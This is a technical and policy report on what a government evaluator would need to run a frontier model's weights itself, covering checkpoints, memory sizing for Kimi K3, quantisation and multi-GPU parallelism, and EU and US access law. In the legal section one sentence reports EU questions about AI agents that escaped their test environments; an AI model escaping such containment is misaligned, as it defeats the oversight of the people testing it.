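# Running frontier AI model weights outside the developer's infrastructure: the engineering, staff and compute required

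## What a model's weights are and what is needed to run them

The weights, or parameters, of an AI model are the numbers it learned in training. The model consists of these weights and the code that specifies how to combine them. Frontier models, the most capable of their time, have hundreds of billions to trillions of weights. Developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic keep their weights private and offer access to the model through an online service, while other companies publish theirs for anyone to download. Running a model on machines controlled by the user rather than the developer is called self-hosting.

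If a government body such as the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) or the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) received a frontier model's weights on encrypted drives, its staff would need several other things before they could run an experiment. They would need accelerators, which are chips for the arithmetic of neural networks (such as Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs), with enough combined memory to hold all the weights at once. They would also need three things that the drives might not contain: software that applies the weights in the right order, a few small files for converting text into numbers and back, and some evidence that their copy behaves as the developer's does.

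### What a checkpoint contains and what it lacks

A checkpoint is the set of files that stores a model's weights. It contains tensors, which are large grids of numbers, each with a name, a shape and a number format. A trillion weights at 16 bits (2 bytes) each take up about 2 terabytes, which developers usually split across many files. The tensors don't include instructions for which of them to multiply first or what to do with the result.

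The policy literature tends to use "model" for something larger than this. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, a report for the Royal United Services Institute, a London defence think tank, define a model as the trained network with both its architecture and its weights. A system, for them, is what results when someone builds that model into an application with an interface, data pipelines and safety filters. Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson (2024), in *Model Access should be a Key Concern in AI Governance*, draw the line in much the same place: code and weights belong to the model, GPUs and user interfaces to the system. By either definition, a team with only a checkpoint has less than a model. The missing pieces are these:

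| Item | What it does | What happens if it is missing or wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture code | Fixes the order and form of every operation on the weights | The model does not run, or it runs with small numerical errors |
| Tokenizer | Cuts text into units and gives each one a number | Nonsense, or errors confined to rare words and symbols |
| Chat template | Arranges instructions, messages and tool results in the format that the model saw in training | Fluent answers, lower scores, failed tool calls |
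| Recommended settings | Fix how randomly the model picks its words, how long it may reason, and so on | Scores drift from the developer's with no visible fault |
| Inference engine | Loads the weights onto the chips and answers requests | Nothing runs |
| Draft model | Guesses upcoming words for the large model to check | Correct output, but slower |

The draft model is the only item a team can do without. It is a small network that proposes the next several units of text, which the large model checks in a single pass, keeping those that meet an acceptance rule. With the standard rule, the output has the same statistical distribution as the large model's own, so leaving out the draft model only makes generation slower. The slowdown can still be considerable in evaluations where the model works on one task for hours.

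Companies that publish weights usually include a configuration file with the architecture's dimensions, the tokenizer, the template and default settings in the same download. The architecture code is often already in public inference engines such as vLLM and SGLang, or is added around the time of release. The developer of a private model has to hand over each item separately, and some may be hard to extract from the rest of the software that serves its customers.

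### One request, step by step

An evaluation harness is software that sets tasks for the model and scores the answers. When it sends the model a 200-word chemistry question, the chat template first wraps the question in control tokens, which mark where the user's message begins and ends and where the answer should start. The tokenizer then cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and replaces each with its number in a fixed vocabulary. The 200 words become perhaps 270 tokens.

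The model converts each token into a vector, a list of several thousand numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers, often 60 or more. Each layer does two things. Attention mixes information from earlier tokens into the vector of each token, and a feed-forward network then transforms every vector separately. For attention, the layer computes three shorter vectors from each token: a query q, a key k and a value v. The output for token t is a weighted sum over the tokens s up to and including t:

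output(t) = Σ a(t,s) · v(s), with a(t,s) = softmax over s of [ q(t) · k(s) / √d ]

Here d is the number of entries in each key vector, and the softmax function turns any set of scores into positive shares that add up to one.

Many recent large models replace the feed-forward network with a mixture of experts. Each layer then has many parallel networks, called experts, and a small router that sends each token to a few of them. A model with a trillion weights might use only some tens of billions for any one token, which greatly reduces the arithmetic. The system must still keep every expert in memory, because the next token may go to different ones.

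The engine handles the request in two phases. In prefill, it processes all 270 prompt tokens together and produces the first token of the answer. In decode, it produces the remaining tokens one at a time. The formula above shows that a token's key and value depend only on that token and the ones before it, so they never change once computed. The engine therefore stores them in the KV cache (for "key" and "value") and computes only the new token's vectors at each step, which keeps decode practical. The cache grows with every token and every simultaneous request, and it takes up memory on the chips that the weights also need. Prefill mostly needs fast arithmetic, while decode mostly needs fast memory because the chips must read through the active weights again for each new token.

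At the end of every step the last layer gives a score z to each entry in the vocabulary, and the engine turns the scores into probabilities:

p(i) = exp(z(i)/T) / Σ exp(z(j)/T)

T is the temperature, one of the recommended settings. If three candidate tokens score 2, 1 and 0, the top one has a probability of 67% at T = 1 and 87% at T = 0.5. If two teams use the same weights at different temperatures, their experiments therefore differ measurably.

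Storing the weights in fewer bits, called quantisation, shrinks the trillion-weight model from 2 terabytes at 16 bits to 1 terabyte at 8 bits and half a terabyte at 4. The rounding changes the weights slightly, and the loss of accuracy depends on the method and the task. A team that quantises a checkpoint to fit its machines has made a new variant of the model, and the developer's published scores may not apply to it.

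Even half a terabyte is more than the fast memory of a typical accelerator, so the engine spreads the weights over a node (one server, usually with eight accelerators) or several nodes. For every token, the chips have to exchange partial results within each layer or between layers, over links called the interconnect. Links inside a node are normally much faster than the network between nodes, so a cluster with enough total memory can still run a model slowly.

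### Open-weight and closed models

The code and information available to a team at the start depend on who wrote the code that runs the model and whether they published it. Anyone may download the weights of an open-weight model. Its architecture code is generally public too, engine developers add support for it publicly, and users post their speeds, bugs and fixes. Government institutes have also evaluated such models. The public record on running them is therefore large, though uneven in quality.

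A closed model is one whose weights the developer keeps. The developer also owns the code that runs it, may have written that code for particular chips, and has no reason to publish it. Outsiders rarely get access to the weights or the code. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes external evaluators who often have only "black-box" access, meaning that they can send queries and read outputs, and who get days rather than weeks to work. UK AISI and Apollo Research, a private evaluator, had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Hurel and colleagues' Google-supported study of secure access to closed models drew on 39 experts, but it covered only private evaluators and independent researchers, not government regulators. Neither work is about a government running its own copy of a model.

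Most of the evidence on self-hosting therefore comes from open-weight models, and how well it applies to closed ones has to be inferred. Some of it should carry over easily, because a trillion weights take the same space whoever trained them, and prefill and decode work the same way in any model of this general design. Estimates of engineering time carry over less well and could be too high or too low. If a developer sends its own engine and a few engineers, a government team might get the model running faster than it could set up a new open-weight model on its own. If the developer sends only weights and documentation, the team would have to rebuild software that has no public version to compare against, which seems likely to take much longer.

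### What counts as a first experiment

Here, "first experiment" means a benchmark result that the team can trust because it has checked its copy of the model. A fluent reply does not count, because a model with the wrong template or a small error in its architecture code can still write good English.

The bar is there because a score alone cannot show whether a copy works correctly. If a team's copy solves 60% of a set of cyberattack tasks and the developer has reported 75%, the copy may have a fault or the developer's figure may be inflated. Faults in a copy usually lower scores, so in a test for dangerous capabilities the likely mistake is to miss a capability that exists, which Charnock and colleagues call a false negative. For a government, that is probably worse than finding a capability that doesn't exist. To check a copy, a team mainly puts the same questions to it and to the developer's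 own service and compares the answers. A team that cannot reach the service, or at least get reference outputs from it, will therefore struggle to reach a first experiment in this sense.

### Why a government might hold weights, and what the law allows

Governments can test models without holding a copy of the weights, but having a copy offers some advantages. Charnock and colleagues argue that deeper access makes evaluations more rigorous, because safeguards on the public service can hide a model's capabilities and query limits can leave results statistically weak. They add that lasting access to an unchanged model lets others replicate a result. A government with its own copy would have both kinds of access, could test for as long as it liked, and could use classified questions without showing them to the developer. The main drawback is security, since a second copy gives thieves another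 target. Hurel and colleagues include model theft among their seven categories of risk. Depth of access alone is a fairly weak reason to hold a copy because, as Charnock and colleagues point out, evaluators can use some tools for inspecting a model's internals through a controlled interface, without receiving the weights. Independence, secrecy and permanence are stronger reasons.

In the European Union, Article 92 of the AI Act lets the Commission's AI Office evaluate a general-purpose model either to assess compliance, where the information it has gathered is insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks at Union level. The Commission may request access for this "through APIs or further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". The word "weights" does not appear in the article. The European Commission's *Article 92* entry on its AI Act Service Desk reproduces the text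 in force as of 27 July 2026.

Under Article 2 of the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (20 July 2026), the Commission's access to a model may include the model's weights, its source code, the infrastructure that hosts it, and the means to inspect and modify the system's state while it runs. This access may extend to every level that the provider gives its own employees. The Commission must specify the components and the time limit in its decision, and it may set minimum requirements for latency and throughput. It may also require the provider to switch off logging that would record the Commission's tests.

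This most naturally means access on the provider's machines. Requirements for latency and throughput mainly make sense if the provider runs the model, and Article 2 does not mention delivering a copy. It is unclear whether "access to model weights" could include a transfer, and the Commission does not seem to have tested this. Its enforcement powers over general-purpose models date from 2 August 2026, and the AI Office sent its first formal questions on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In November it sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about AI agents that had escaped their test environments, ECO reported in *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). Commissioner Henna Virkkunen told reporters that the first steps are always requests for information, and that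 investigations are also possible. By early December 2026 there was no public sign of an access decision under Article 92. The European Commission's *Call for participants*, published on 27 November, is for a January 2027 workshop on "embedded evaluation", in which independent evaluators work inside the provider with access like an employee's. If anything, this suggests that the Commission may prefer to send evaluators to the model.

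As written, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), or S. 2938, goes further. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the bill on 29 September 2025. It would create an evaluation programme in the Department of Energy for systems that took more than 10^26 operations to train. Developers would have to provide, on request, the materials necessary for the programme, which may include the underlying code, the training data, "model weights or other adjustable parameters", "the interface engine or other implementation" (probably a slip for "inference engine"), and detailed information about training and architecture. A developer that refused could not deploy its system and would face a fine of at least $1 million a day.

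This list is useful to an engineer because it separates code, weights and engine. It does not name the tokenizer, chat template or settings, though the general wording about necessary materials would presumably cover them. The bill does not provide for the developer's engineers to help with installation, which could be the larger omission.

S. 2938 is not law and is unlikely to become law in its present form. The Senate referred it to the Commerce Committee on introduction. Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, reported in September that the two senators were pressing congressional leaders for a vote, but no vote appears to have followed. The bill lapses when the 119th Congress ends in early January 2027. Its sponsors could reintroduce it, but Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) calls the scope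 and timing of any new law uncertain under divided government. Attention has also moved to other bills. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, count three serious frontier AI bills, the SAFE AI, MONITOR and FRONTIER Acts, all of which would set up an evaluation regime under a new regulator in the Commerce Department. The accord that the heads of the large AI companies signed with President Trump in September is voluntary and deals largely with internal and external auditors, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). As of December 2026, a US agency that wanted a closed model's weights would most likely need an agreement with the developer, which would also have to cover the engine, the small files and the engineers' time.

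## How much memory the model needs and which machines can hold it

A team can work out what hardware a model needs before writing any code to run it. The calculation uses the number of parameters, the format the developer stores them in and a few dimensions of the architecture. The result is a minimum, and at least one published deployment of a very large model needed noticeably more.

### The sizing calculation

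Besides the weights and the KV cache, the accelerators need working space for activations, compiled programs and the buffers through which the chips exchange data, which engineers lump together as overhead. In symbols:

weights = parameters × bytes per parameter

accelerators = (weights + KV cache) ÷ (usable fraction × memory per accelerator)

The usable fraction leaves room for overhead. Operators can set it in the engine, and published settings for the largest open-weight models are mostly between 0.85 and 0.9. The team then rounds the result up, usually to 8, 16 or 32, because engines normally split each layer into equal slices and the number of slices must divide the model's dimensions evenly.

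A gigabyte (GB) is 10^9 bytes, but many tools print "GB" when they mean a gibibyte, which is 7% larger. *Deploy Kimi K3 on GPU Cloud for Multi-Node 2.8T Inference* (2026), a tutorial by the cloud provider Hyperstack, includes logs from its own machines that list 79.65 gibibytes, or about 85.5 GB, for an Nvidia H100 sold as an 80 GB chip. When memory is tight, confusing the two units can lead to the wrong conclusion about whether a model fits.

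### The KV cache under three kinds of attention

Each layer runs attention in several parallel copies, called heads. In ordinary attention every head keeps a key and a value for every token, so the cache grows as follows:

KV cache = 2 × layers × heads × entries per head × bytes per entry × tokens

"Tokens" means the total over all requests running at once. Ten agents with 100,000 tokens of history each count as a million.

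Developers have found several ways to shrink this. In grouped-query attention, several heads share one key and value, which reduces the "heads" term. In multi-head latent attention (MLA), each layer stores one compressed vector per token and reconstructs the keys and values from it, so the length of that vector replaces 2 × heads × entries in the formula. Linear attention keeps a fixed-size summary for each request and updates it with every token, so for layers that use it, the number of simultaneous requests replaces the number of tokens.

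Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, uses both MLA and linear attention. According to the model card, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, 24 of its 93 layers use MLA and 69 use Kimi Delta Attention (KDA), a linear design. SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3*, a benchmarking firm's profile of the model, lists the other dimensions: 96 heads with 128 entries each, and a compressed vector of 512 entries, to which the configuration adds 64 more for the key. With 2 bytes per entry, the three designs compare like this (K3 itself is the last row, and the other two are hypothetical):

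| Attention in a model of K3's dimensions | Cache per token | One request of 1,048,576 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary attention in all 93 layers | 4.6 MB | 4.8 TB |
| MLA in all 93 layers | 107 kB | 112 GB |
| MLA in 24 layers, KDA in 69 | 27.6 kB | 29 GB, plus a fixed state |

The fixed state is small. According to codepointer's *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*, each KDA head keeps one matrix of 128 × 128 numbers. Across all heads, that comes to about 109 million numbers per request, or 434 MB at 32 bits.

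Hyperstack's log closely matches the formula. The engine reserved 3.62 "GB" on each card for 140,352 tokens, and the formula gives 27.6 kB times 140,352, or 3.61 gibibytes.

Two details of the software increase the memory needed. By default, every card keeps a full copy of the MLA cache, so a million-token request takes 29 GB on each of eight cards unless the operator turns on a setting that splits the cache between them. The engine also reserves extra copies of the KDA state so that it can reuse text it has already processed. SGLang's deployment guide lists four or five copies per request with reuse on and one with it off, and suggests turning reuse off for evaluations whose prompts have little text in common.

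### Kimi K3 worked through

K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, and Moonshot stores most of them in 4 bits. At 4 bits each, all the parameters would take 1,400 GB, but Hyperstack counted 1,560.94 GB on disk, 11% more.

The published dimensions account for the difference. Moonshot's 4-bit format, MXFP4, adds one 8-bit scale for each group of 32 weights, so each weight takes 4.25 bits on average. Moonshot applied the format only to the routed experts. There are 896 of these in each of 92 layers, and each has three matrices of 3,584 × 3,072 entries if K3 follows the usual gated design. That makes 2.72 trillion parameters, which take 1,446 GB. *Deconstructing the Kimi K3 Report* (2026) gives the model's total as 2.78 trillion, which leaves about 57 billion parameters for attention, the shared experts, the output layer and the vision component. These stay mostly in 16 bits and take about 114 GB. The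 sum is 1,561 GB, although the rounding in "2.78 trillion" could move it by 10 GB either way.

Two percent of the parameters take up 7% of the file. For a "4-bit" mixture-of-experts model, 0.56 bytes per parameter is a better rule of thumb than 0.5.

The machines a government is most likely to have or rent compare as follows. They all use Nvidia chips, of which the H100 is the oldest and the B300 the newest.

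| Machine | Memory as sold | After K3's 1,561 GB of weights |
|---|---|---|
| 8 H200 (one node) | 1,128 GB | 433 GB short |
| 8 B200 (one node) | 1,536 GB | 25 GB short |
| 8 B300 (one node) | 2,304 GB | 743 GB left |
| 16 H200 (two nodes) | 2,256 GB | 695 GB left |
| 32 H100 (four nodes) | 2,560 GB | 999 GB left |
| 16 B200 (two nodes) | 3,072 GB | 1,511 GB left |

A B200 node has less than 2% too little memory to hold the weights, and Umans' *Kimi K3 from day zero*, an account by a company that serves the model, points out that the cache needs memory on top of that. For H100s, the formula gives about 26 chips if the cache gets a tenth as much memory as the weights. K3's 96 attention heads can't be split evenly across 26 chips, and the next number that works is 32.

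SGLang publishes launch commands for all four configurations that fit, as well as for eight AMD MI355X chips and for 32 Huawei Ascend A3 cards. The *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* recipe for vLLM, the other main engine, lists a minimum of eight GB300s (B300-class chips paired with Nvidia's own processor) or eight of the AMD chips. But SGLang marks only two of its set-ups, both on a single B300 node, as verified on the final weights, and it warns that nobody has re-measured accuracy on any of them.

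Hyperstack's run on 32 H100s also shows that dividing the weights evenly across the cards can underestimate the memory each one needs. An even split is 45.4 gibibytes per card, but the log recorded 59.63 for loading the weights, nearly a third more. Some tensors were probably copied whole to every card instead of being split, and the engine may also have held extra buffers. The model still fitted, with about 10 gibibytes free on each card after start-up, but it would not have fitted on a cluster sized with only a few percent to spare over the even split.

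A team with a single H200 node has one other option, QuantTrio's *Kimi-K3-Cubic-2.5Bit*, a community version that compresses the experts to 2.5 bits. QuantTrio says it fits on eight H200s with a context of about 700,000 tokens. Moonshot did not make this version, so a team would have to test for itself how closely it behaves like K3.

### Smaller open-weight models, and whether any is larger

Kimi K2.6, an earlier Moonshot model with about 1 trillion parameters, is a useful test of the rule of thumb. At 0.56 bytes per parameter, its weights take up 560 GB. If the cache adds 10% and 85% of each GPU's memory is usable, the model needs 3.8 B200s. NVIDIA's *Kimi-K2.6*, a set of deployment recipes, runs a 4-bit version on four B200s.

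DeepSeek V4 Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters. In a format like K3's, it would take about 0.9 TB, which fits comfortably on a node of eight B200s. Eight H200s would also hold it, but with only about 60 GB left for the cache. At 8 bits per parameter, it would take 1.6 TB and need one B300 node or two B200 nodes.

GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, is probably smaller still. The original GLM-5 had 744 billion parameters. If version 5.2 is the same size, it would take roughly 420 GB at 4 bits and fit on four B200s or one node of eight H100s. At 8 bits it would need a node of H200s. Most well-funded research groups could get this hardware.

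No open-weight model larger than K3 seems to have come out since July. Moonshot published the weights of K3's successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, in early November (TechNode, *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights*, 2026), and it has the same 2.8 trillion parameters (Moonshot AI, *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*). Mistral's Large 4 has 1 trillion (Stanciuc, *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*, 2026), and Amazon's Ergo, released on 1 December, has 1.1 trillion (ABC Money, *Amazon launches Ergo, a 1.1 trillion-parameter open AI model*, 2026). A cluster that holds K3 should therefore hold any open-weight model released by early December 2026, provided the engine supports that model on the cluster's chips and the model's number format is no wider than K3's.

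### The same model in 16, 8 and 4 bits

The weight format greatly affects how much hardware the model needs. K3's 2.78 trillion parameters would take 5.6 TB at 16 bits, which needs four B300 nodes, or 2.8 TB at 8 bits, which needs two. The 1.56 TB version that Moonshot ships fits on one.

Most quantised models are rounded after training, but Moonshot trained K3 with 4-bit rounding from supervised fine-tuning onward, so the 4-bit file is the full-quality model. Unpacking it to 16 bits would use more memory with no benefit.

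Nvidia tested how further conversion affects K3's benchmark scores by changing the model's experts to its own 4-bit format, cutting much of the attention from 16 bits to 8, and comparing the result with the original on six benchmarks. *Kimi-K3-NVFP4* (NVIDIA, 2026) reports that the converted model scored slightly lower on three and slightly higher on the other three, with every gap under one percentage point. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, it scored 92.8% against the original's 93.2%. Nvidia was testing its own product and gave no error bars. Because the experts were already at 4 bits, the results are also little guide to the effect of taking a 16-bit model down to 4 bits in one step, which a team with too little hardware would be tempted to do.

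### Closed models: three assumed sizes

Developers of closed models do not publish parameter counts, so a government cannot run this calculation for their models until it has an agreement with them. The table below uses assumed sizes of 1, 3 and 10 trillion parameters, which are not estimates of any real model. It allows 0.56 bytes per parameter for 4-bit weights, adds 10% for the cache, assumes that 85% of memory is usable, and rounds the number of eight-chip nodes up to a power of two.

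| Assumed parameters | Storage | Weights | B300 nodes | H200 nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 trillion | 4-bit | 0.56 TB | 1 | 1 |
| 1 trillion | 8-bit | 1 TB | 1 | 2 |
| 1 trillion | 16-bit | 2 TB | 2 | 4 |
| 3 trillion | 4-bit | 1.7 TB | 1 | 2 |
| 3 trillion | 8-bit | 3 TB | 2 | 4 |
| 3 trillion | 16-bit | 6 TB | 4 | 8 |
| 10 trillion | 4-bit | 5.6 TB | 4 | 8 |
| 10 trillion | 8-bit | 10 TB | 8 | 16 |
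| 10 trillion | 16-bit | 20 TB | 16 | 32 |

The hardware needed ranges from a single node to 256 H200s, and much of that variation comes from the number of bits used to store each parameter. A 3-trillion-parameter model at 16 bits per parameter needs about as much memory as a 10-trillion-parameter model at 4 bits.

The cache allowance is the weakest assumption, though it is roughly right for a model built like K3. If a closed model of K3's dimensions used ordinary attention, twenty simultaneous requests of 100,000 tokens would need about 9 TB of cache, several times the size of the weights. Grouped-query attention, with eight query heads sharing each key and value head, would reduce that to a little over 1 TB. K3's own design needs 55 GB, not counting duplicate copies. A developer serving long contexts to millions of customers seems unlikely to use ordinary attention, but outsiders cannot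 rule out any design between that and K3's.

A government negotiating for weights would therefore do better to ask for the checkpoint size in bytes and the cache size in bytes per token than for the parameter count. Those two numbers are enough to work out most of the hardware requirements, and the developer can share them without disclosing much about how it trained the model.

### Copying and loading the files

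Storage is cheap next to the accelerators, but the copying takes time. At full line speed, the transfer times are:

| Checkpoint | 1 Gbit/s | 10 Gbit/s | 100 Gbit/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| K3, 1.56 TB | 3.5 hours | 21 minutes | 2 minutes |
| 3 trillion at 16 bits, 6 TB | 13 hours | 80 minutes | 8 minutes |
| 10 trillion at 16 bits, 20 TB | 44 hours | 4.4 hours | 27 minutes |

Real transfers are slower. Hyperstack downloaded K3 to each of its four nodes in about 32 minutes, or about 6.5 Gbit/s per node. NVIDIA's *Kimi-K3*, a guide to running the model with its Dynamo serving software, warns that the download can take several hours. If the weights arrive on encrypted drives instead, the drive's read speed is the limit. Reading K3 once at 1 GB per second takes 26 minutes, and a checksum to confirm that nothing changed in transit may need a second pass.

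Hyperstack's set-up needed a full copy of the weights on every node, because each card reads its own slices from the local disk, so its four nodes held 6.24 TB in total. A shared file system, which Nvidia uses in its recipes, needs only one copy, but all the nodes then read from it at once. With either approach, storage of at least twice the checkpoint's size is sensible, since a team that converts the weights to another format will want to keep the original.

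The server next loads the weights from disk into the accelerators, and must do so again at every restart. On Hyperstack's H100s, loading took a little over five minutes, and the server was answering requests eleven minutes after launch. Nvidia needed about 18 minutes to start its version on eight B300s with a fast loader, and reports that the default loader was substantially slower. These delays are small for a service that runs for weeks, but they add up when engineers are looking for a fault, because many setting changes require a restart. At 18 minutes per restart, engineers can make perhaps 20 attempts in a working day.

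### Holding the model and serving it

K3 fit on Hyperstack's cluster and answered questions correctly, and the server accepted requests of up to 1,048,576 tokens. But the engine had reserved cache for only 140,352 tokens in total, because SGLang's context-length setting limits the length of a request without reserving the memory to run it. The server would also admit up to 49 requests at once, which would leave an average of fewer than 3,000 tokens of cache for each. In practice it could run only one long agent task at a time. Giving the spare 10 gibibytes per card to the cache would raise the total to perhaps half a million tokens, half of the advertised context.

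A B300 node has more room. Nvidia validated its version of K3 on one with up to 32 simultaneous requests of up to 196,608 tokens each, and notes that operators can lower one limit to raise the other. vLLM's recipe recommends several nodes for "real production traffic". Moonshot recommends 64 or more accelerators joined by fast links because, according to Hyperstack, the model runs more efficiently when more chips can exchange data quickly.

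A government team has no production traffic to serve, so the smallest machine that holds a model is probably enough for a first look at it, but that machine may be too slow for a full set of agent evaluations. Nvidia tuned its K3 recipes to give each user around 50 tokens per second. In its own tests, 32 H200s gave each of four simultaneous agent sessions about 40 tokens per second, while 16 GB300s, helped by a draft model, ran 24 sessions at about 58 each. Suppose an evaluation has 500 tasks, each repeated five times to get usable statistics, and each run lasts an hour. The evaluation would take 26 days with four sessions at a time and a little over four days with 24. A team could run more sessions in parallel if it accepted slower answers from each, so these are not hard limits. They do suggest that an evaluation could take weeks longer on a cluster chosen only because the weights fit.

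## Dividing the model among many GPUs

A team with enough GPUs to hold a model must decide which GPU stores which weights. This decision also determines what data the GPUs must send each other for every token, and for a model of K3's size these transfers take up much of the time. Engines offer four basic methods: tensor, pipeline, data and expert parallelism. Most large installations combine several.

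### Four ways to divide the work

Tensor parallelism cuts every large weight matrix into slices and gives one slice to each GPU. Each GPU multiplies the token's vector by its slice to get part of the result. The GPUs then add their parts together in an exchange called an all-reduce, which gives every GPU the full sum. A layer needs one all-reduce after attention and another after the feed-forward network or the experts, and no GPU can continue until the exchange ends.

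K3 has 93 attention layers and 92 expert layers, so each token needs about 185 all-reduces. *SGLang and Miles Add Day-0 Support for Kimi K3* (2026), from LMSYS, the open-source organisation behind SGLang, reports 112.5 tokens per second for a single request without a draft model. That is about 9 milliseconds per token, or 48 microseconds for each all-reduce and the arithmetic before it. A link that added 10 microseconds to every all-reduce would make each token take a fifth longer. Engineers therefore usually keep tensor parallelism inside a node, where the GPUs communicate over NVLink, Nvidia's direct link between its chips. SGLang's developers started at 44 tokens per second and gained 68, of which 28 came from faster communication, more than from any other kind of improvement.

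Very thin slices also use the chips inefficiently. DeepSeek-V3, an earlier Chinese open-weight model, has feed-forward matrices 18,432 entries wide. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) points out that splitting them 32 ways gives slices of 576 entries, and 576 is not a multiple of 128, the block size GPUs handle best.

Tensor parallelism also makes every GPU keep a full copy of K3's MLA cache by default, because MLA has a single key-value head and the cache can't be split by head. SGLang can split it by token position instead. With eight GPUs, each one stores the cache entries for every eighth token and computes attention over those, and one extra exchange per layer merges the partial results without approximation. On K3 this makes room for about 7.9 times as much cached text.

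Pipeline parallelism divides the model by layer. With eight GPUs, each would hold about twelve of K3's 93 layers and pass its intermediate results to the next. The GPUs communicate only to pass on these results, so the method can run over a slower link, such as the network between nodes. SGLang's standard layout for two B200 nodes uses pipeline parallelism between the nodes, with half the layers on each, and tensor parallelism within each node.

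A single token passes through the pipeline's stages one after another, leaving the other GPUs idle. The method works well when there is enough work to fill all the stages, as in prefill, where the engine cuts long prompts into chunks that follow each other through the pipeline. LMSYS found that 91% of the hand-off time then overlaps with computation on the next chunk and adds no delay. SGLang's deployment guide reports measurements on sixteen GB200s (the B200 counterpart of the GB300) with prompts of 8,192 tokens. With 32 simultaneous requests, a sixteen-stage pipeline processed 4,550 prompt tokens per second per GPU, against 1,652 for tensor parallelism over all sixteen. Below about eight requests, the pipeline was partly empty and processed 1,227 tokens per second per GPU, against 1,947 for a layout that combined tensor and expert parallelism.

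Data parallelism copies weights across GPUs rather than splitting them. Two clusters that each hold a full copy of a model can serve twice as many requests as one, without exchanging data. A second copy of K3 takes another 1.56 TB of memory, so large deployments usually copy only the attention layers. Each GPU then runs attention for its own requests, stores the cache for only those requests, and doesn't need to communicate with other GPUs during that step. However, K3's attention weights take up about 72 GB, over a third of a B200's memory.

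Expert parallelism keeps each expert whole and spreads the experts over the GPUs. The weights stay in place, and each layer sends tokens to the GPUs that hold their chosen experts and then back. This traffic runs between every pair of GPUs in the group, so if the group is larger than one node, some of it has to cross the network.

### One token through sixteen GPUs

Suppose that K3 runs on two nodes of eight B200s, A and B. Each node has its own copy of the attention layers, sliced over its eight GPUs, and the sixteen GPUs share each layer's 896 routed experts, 56 apiece. A token from a user's prompt is in node A and has just reached an expert layer. vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026) describes what its engine does in prefill:

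1. The GPUs of node A have each computed part of the token's attention output. They add the parts over NVLink in a way that leaves the sum for each token on just one GPU, say GPU 3.
2. GPU 3 scores the 896 experts, picks sixteen for this token, and compresses the token's vector to 3,584 numbers.
3. GPU 3 sends the compressed vector to each GPU that holds one of the sixteen experts. The other GPUs do the same with their own tokens at the same moment, in what engineers call an all-to-all exchange.
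4. Each GPU sorts the tokens it has received by expert and runs the experts on them.
5. The results return in a second all-to-all. GPU 3 combines them, expands the result to full width, and adds the output of two shared experts that process every token.
6. The GPUs of node A exchange their tokens over NVLink, so that all eight hold the whole batch before the next attention layer.

If the router spreads its choices evenly, the sixteen experts sit on about ten different GPUs, five of them in node B. The compressed vector takes up 7 kB at 16 bits. If each GPU needs only one copy for all its chosen experts, node A sends about 37 kB to node B for this token and receives as much back, or 3.4 MB each way over 92 layers. A 100,000-token prompt would require 340 GB each way, divided among the eight GPUs of node A. Engines can halve this by rounding the vectors to 8 bits before sending them.

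In decode, each session adds only one token per step, so the GPUs exchange far less data, but each step still needs 184 all-to-all exchanges in sequence. According to vLLM, the network can limit each user's speed under wide expert parallelism, while tensor parallelism is fast for each user but leaves little room for cache and so serves few users.

### Separate machines for prefill and decode

Prefill and decode put different demands on the chips, so the best layout for one is rarely the best for the other. They also interrupt each other when one engine handles both. For example, answers in progress pause while the GPUs process a long prompt. On a single B300 node running K3, Umans saw gaps of up to about 22 seconds between tokens. The worst gap fell to 1.26 seconds after Umans turned on a setting that mixes pieces of prompts with decode steps.

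With expert parallelism, a delay on one GPU spreads to the rest of its group, because all the GPUs must exchange data at every expert layer. According to vLLM, a GPU without any requests must run dummy passes so that the exchanges can complete, and a single heavy prefill can delay the entire group. DeepEP, the library that DeepSeek published for these exchanges, has one mode for long prompts and another for fast decode, but a single group cannot use both while its GPUs run attention independently.

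Many large deployments therefore give each phase its own machines. For each request, a prefill server and a decode server first make contact. The decode server then reserves memory for the cache and signals that it is ready. The prefill server processes the prompt and sends the cache over using RDMA, which lets one machine write into another's memory without going through the second machine's processor. The transfer runs in the background, so neither server has to stop other work for it. Finally, the decode server writes the answer.

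K3 requires moving the KDA state as well as the MLA cache. For a million-token prompt, the two total about 29.4 GB, which takes 2.4 seconds to transfer at 100 Gbit/s. Umans needed 150.7 seconds to process a prompt of that length from scratch on two B200 nodes, so the transfer adds little time. The transfer has to be exact, so vLLM's developers made their connector write zeros into any part of a memory block that the transfer leaves unfilled, because data from an earlier request could otherwise remain there.

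The main drawback of running the phases separately is the extra hardware, since both groups of machines must hold all the weights. NVIDIA's recipes for K3 use 16 GB200s when one engine runs both phases and 32 when the phases run separately.

### Uneven load among experts

In practice, tokens don't spread evenly over the experts, although the sixteen-GPU example assumed they did. In LMSYS's DeepSeek system, a small group of experts handled much of the load and most saw little use. The GPUs with popular experts finish last, and the others wait for them. The problem grows with the number of GPUs, because each one holds fewer experts, so popular and little-used experts are less likely to balance out on it.

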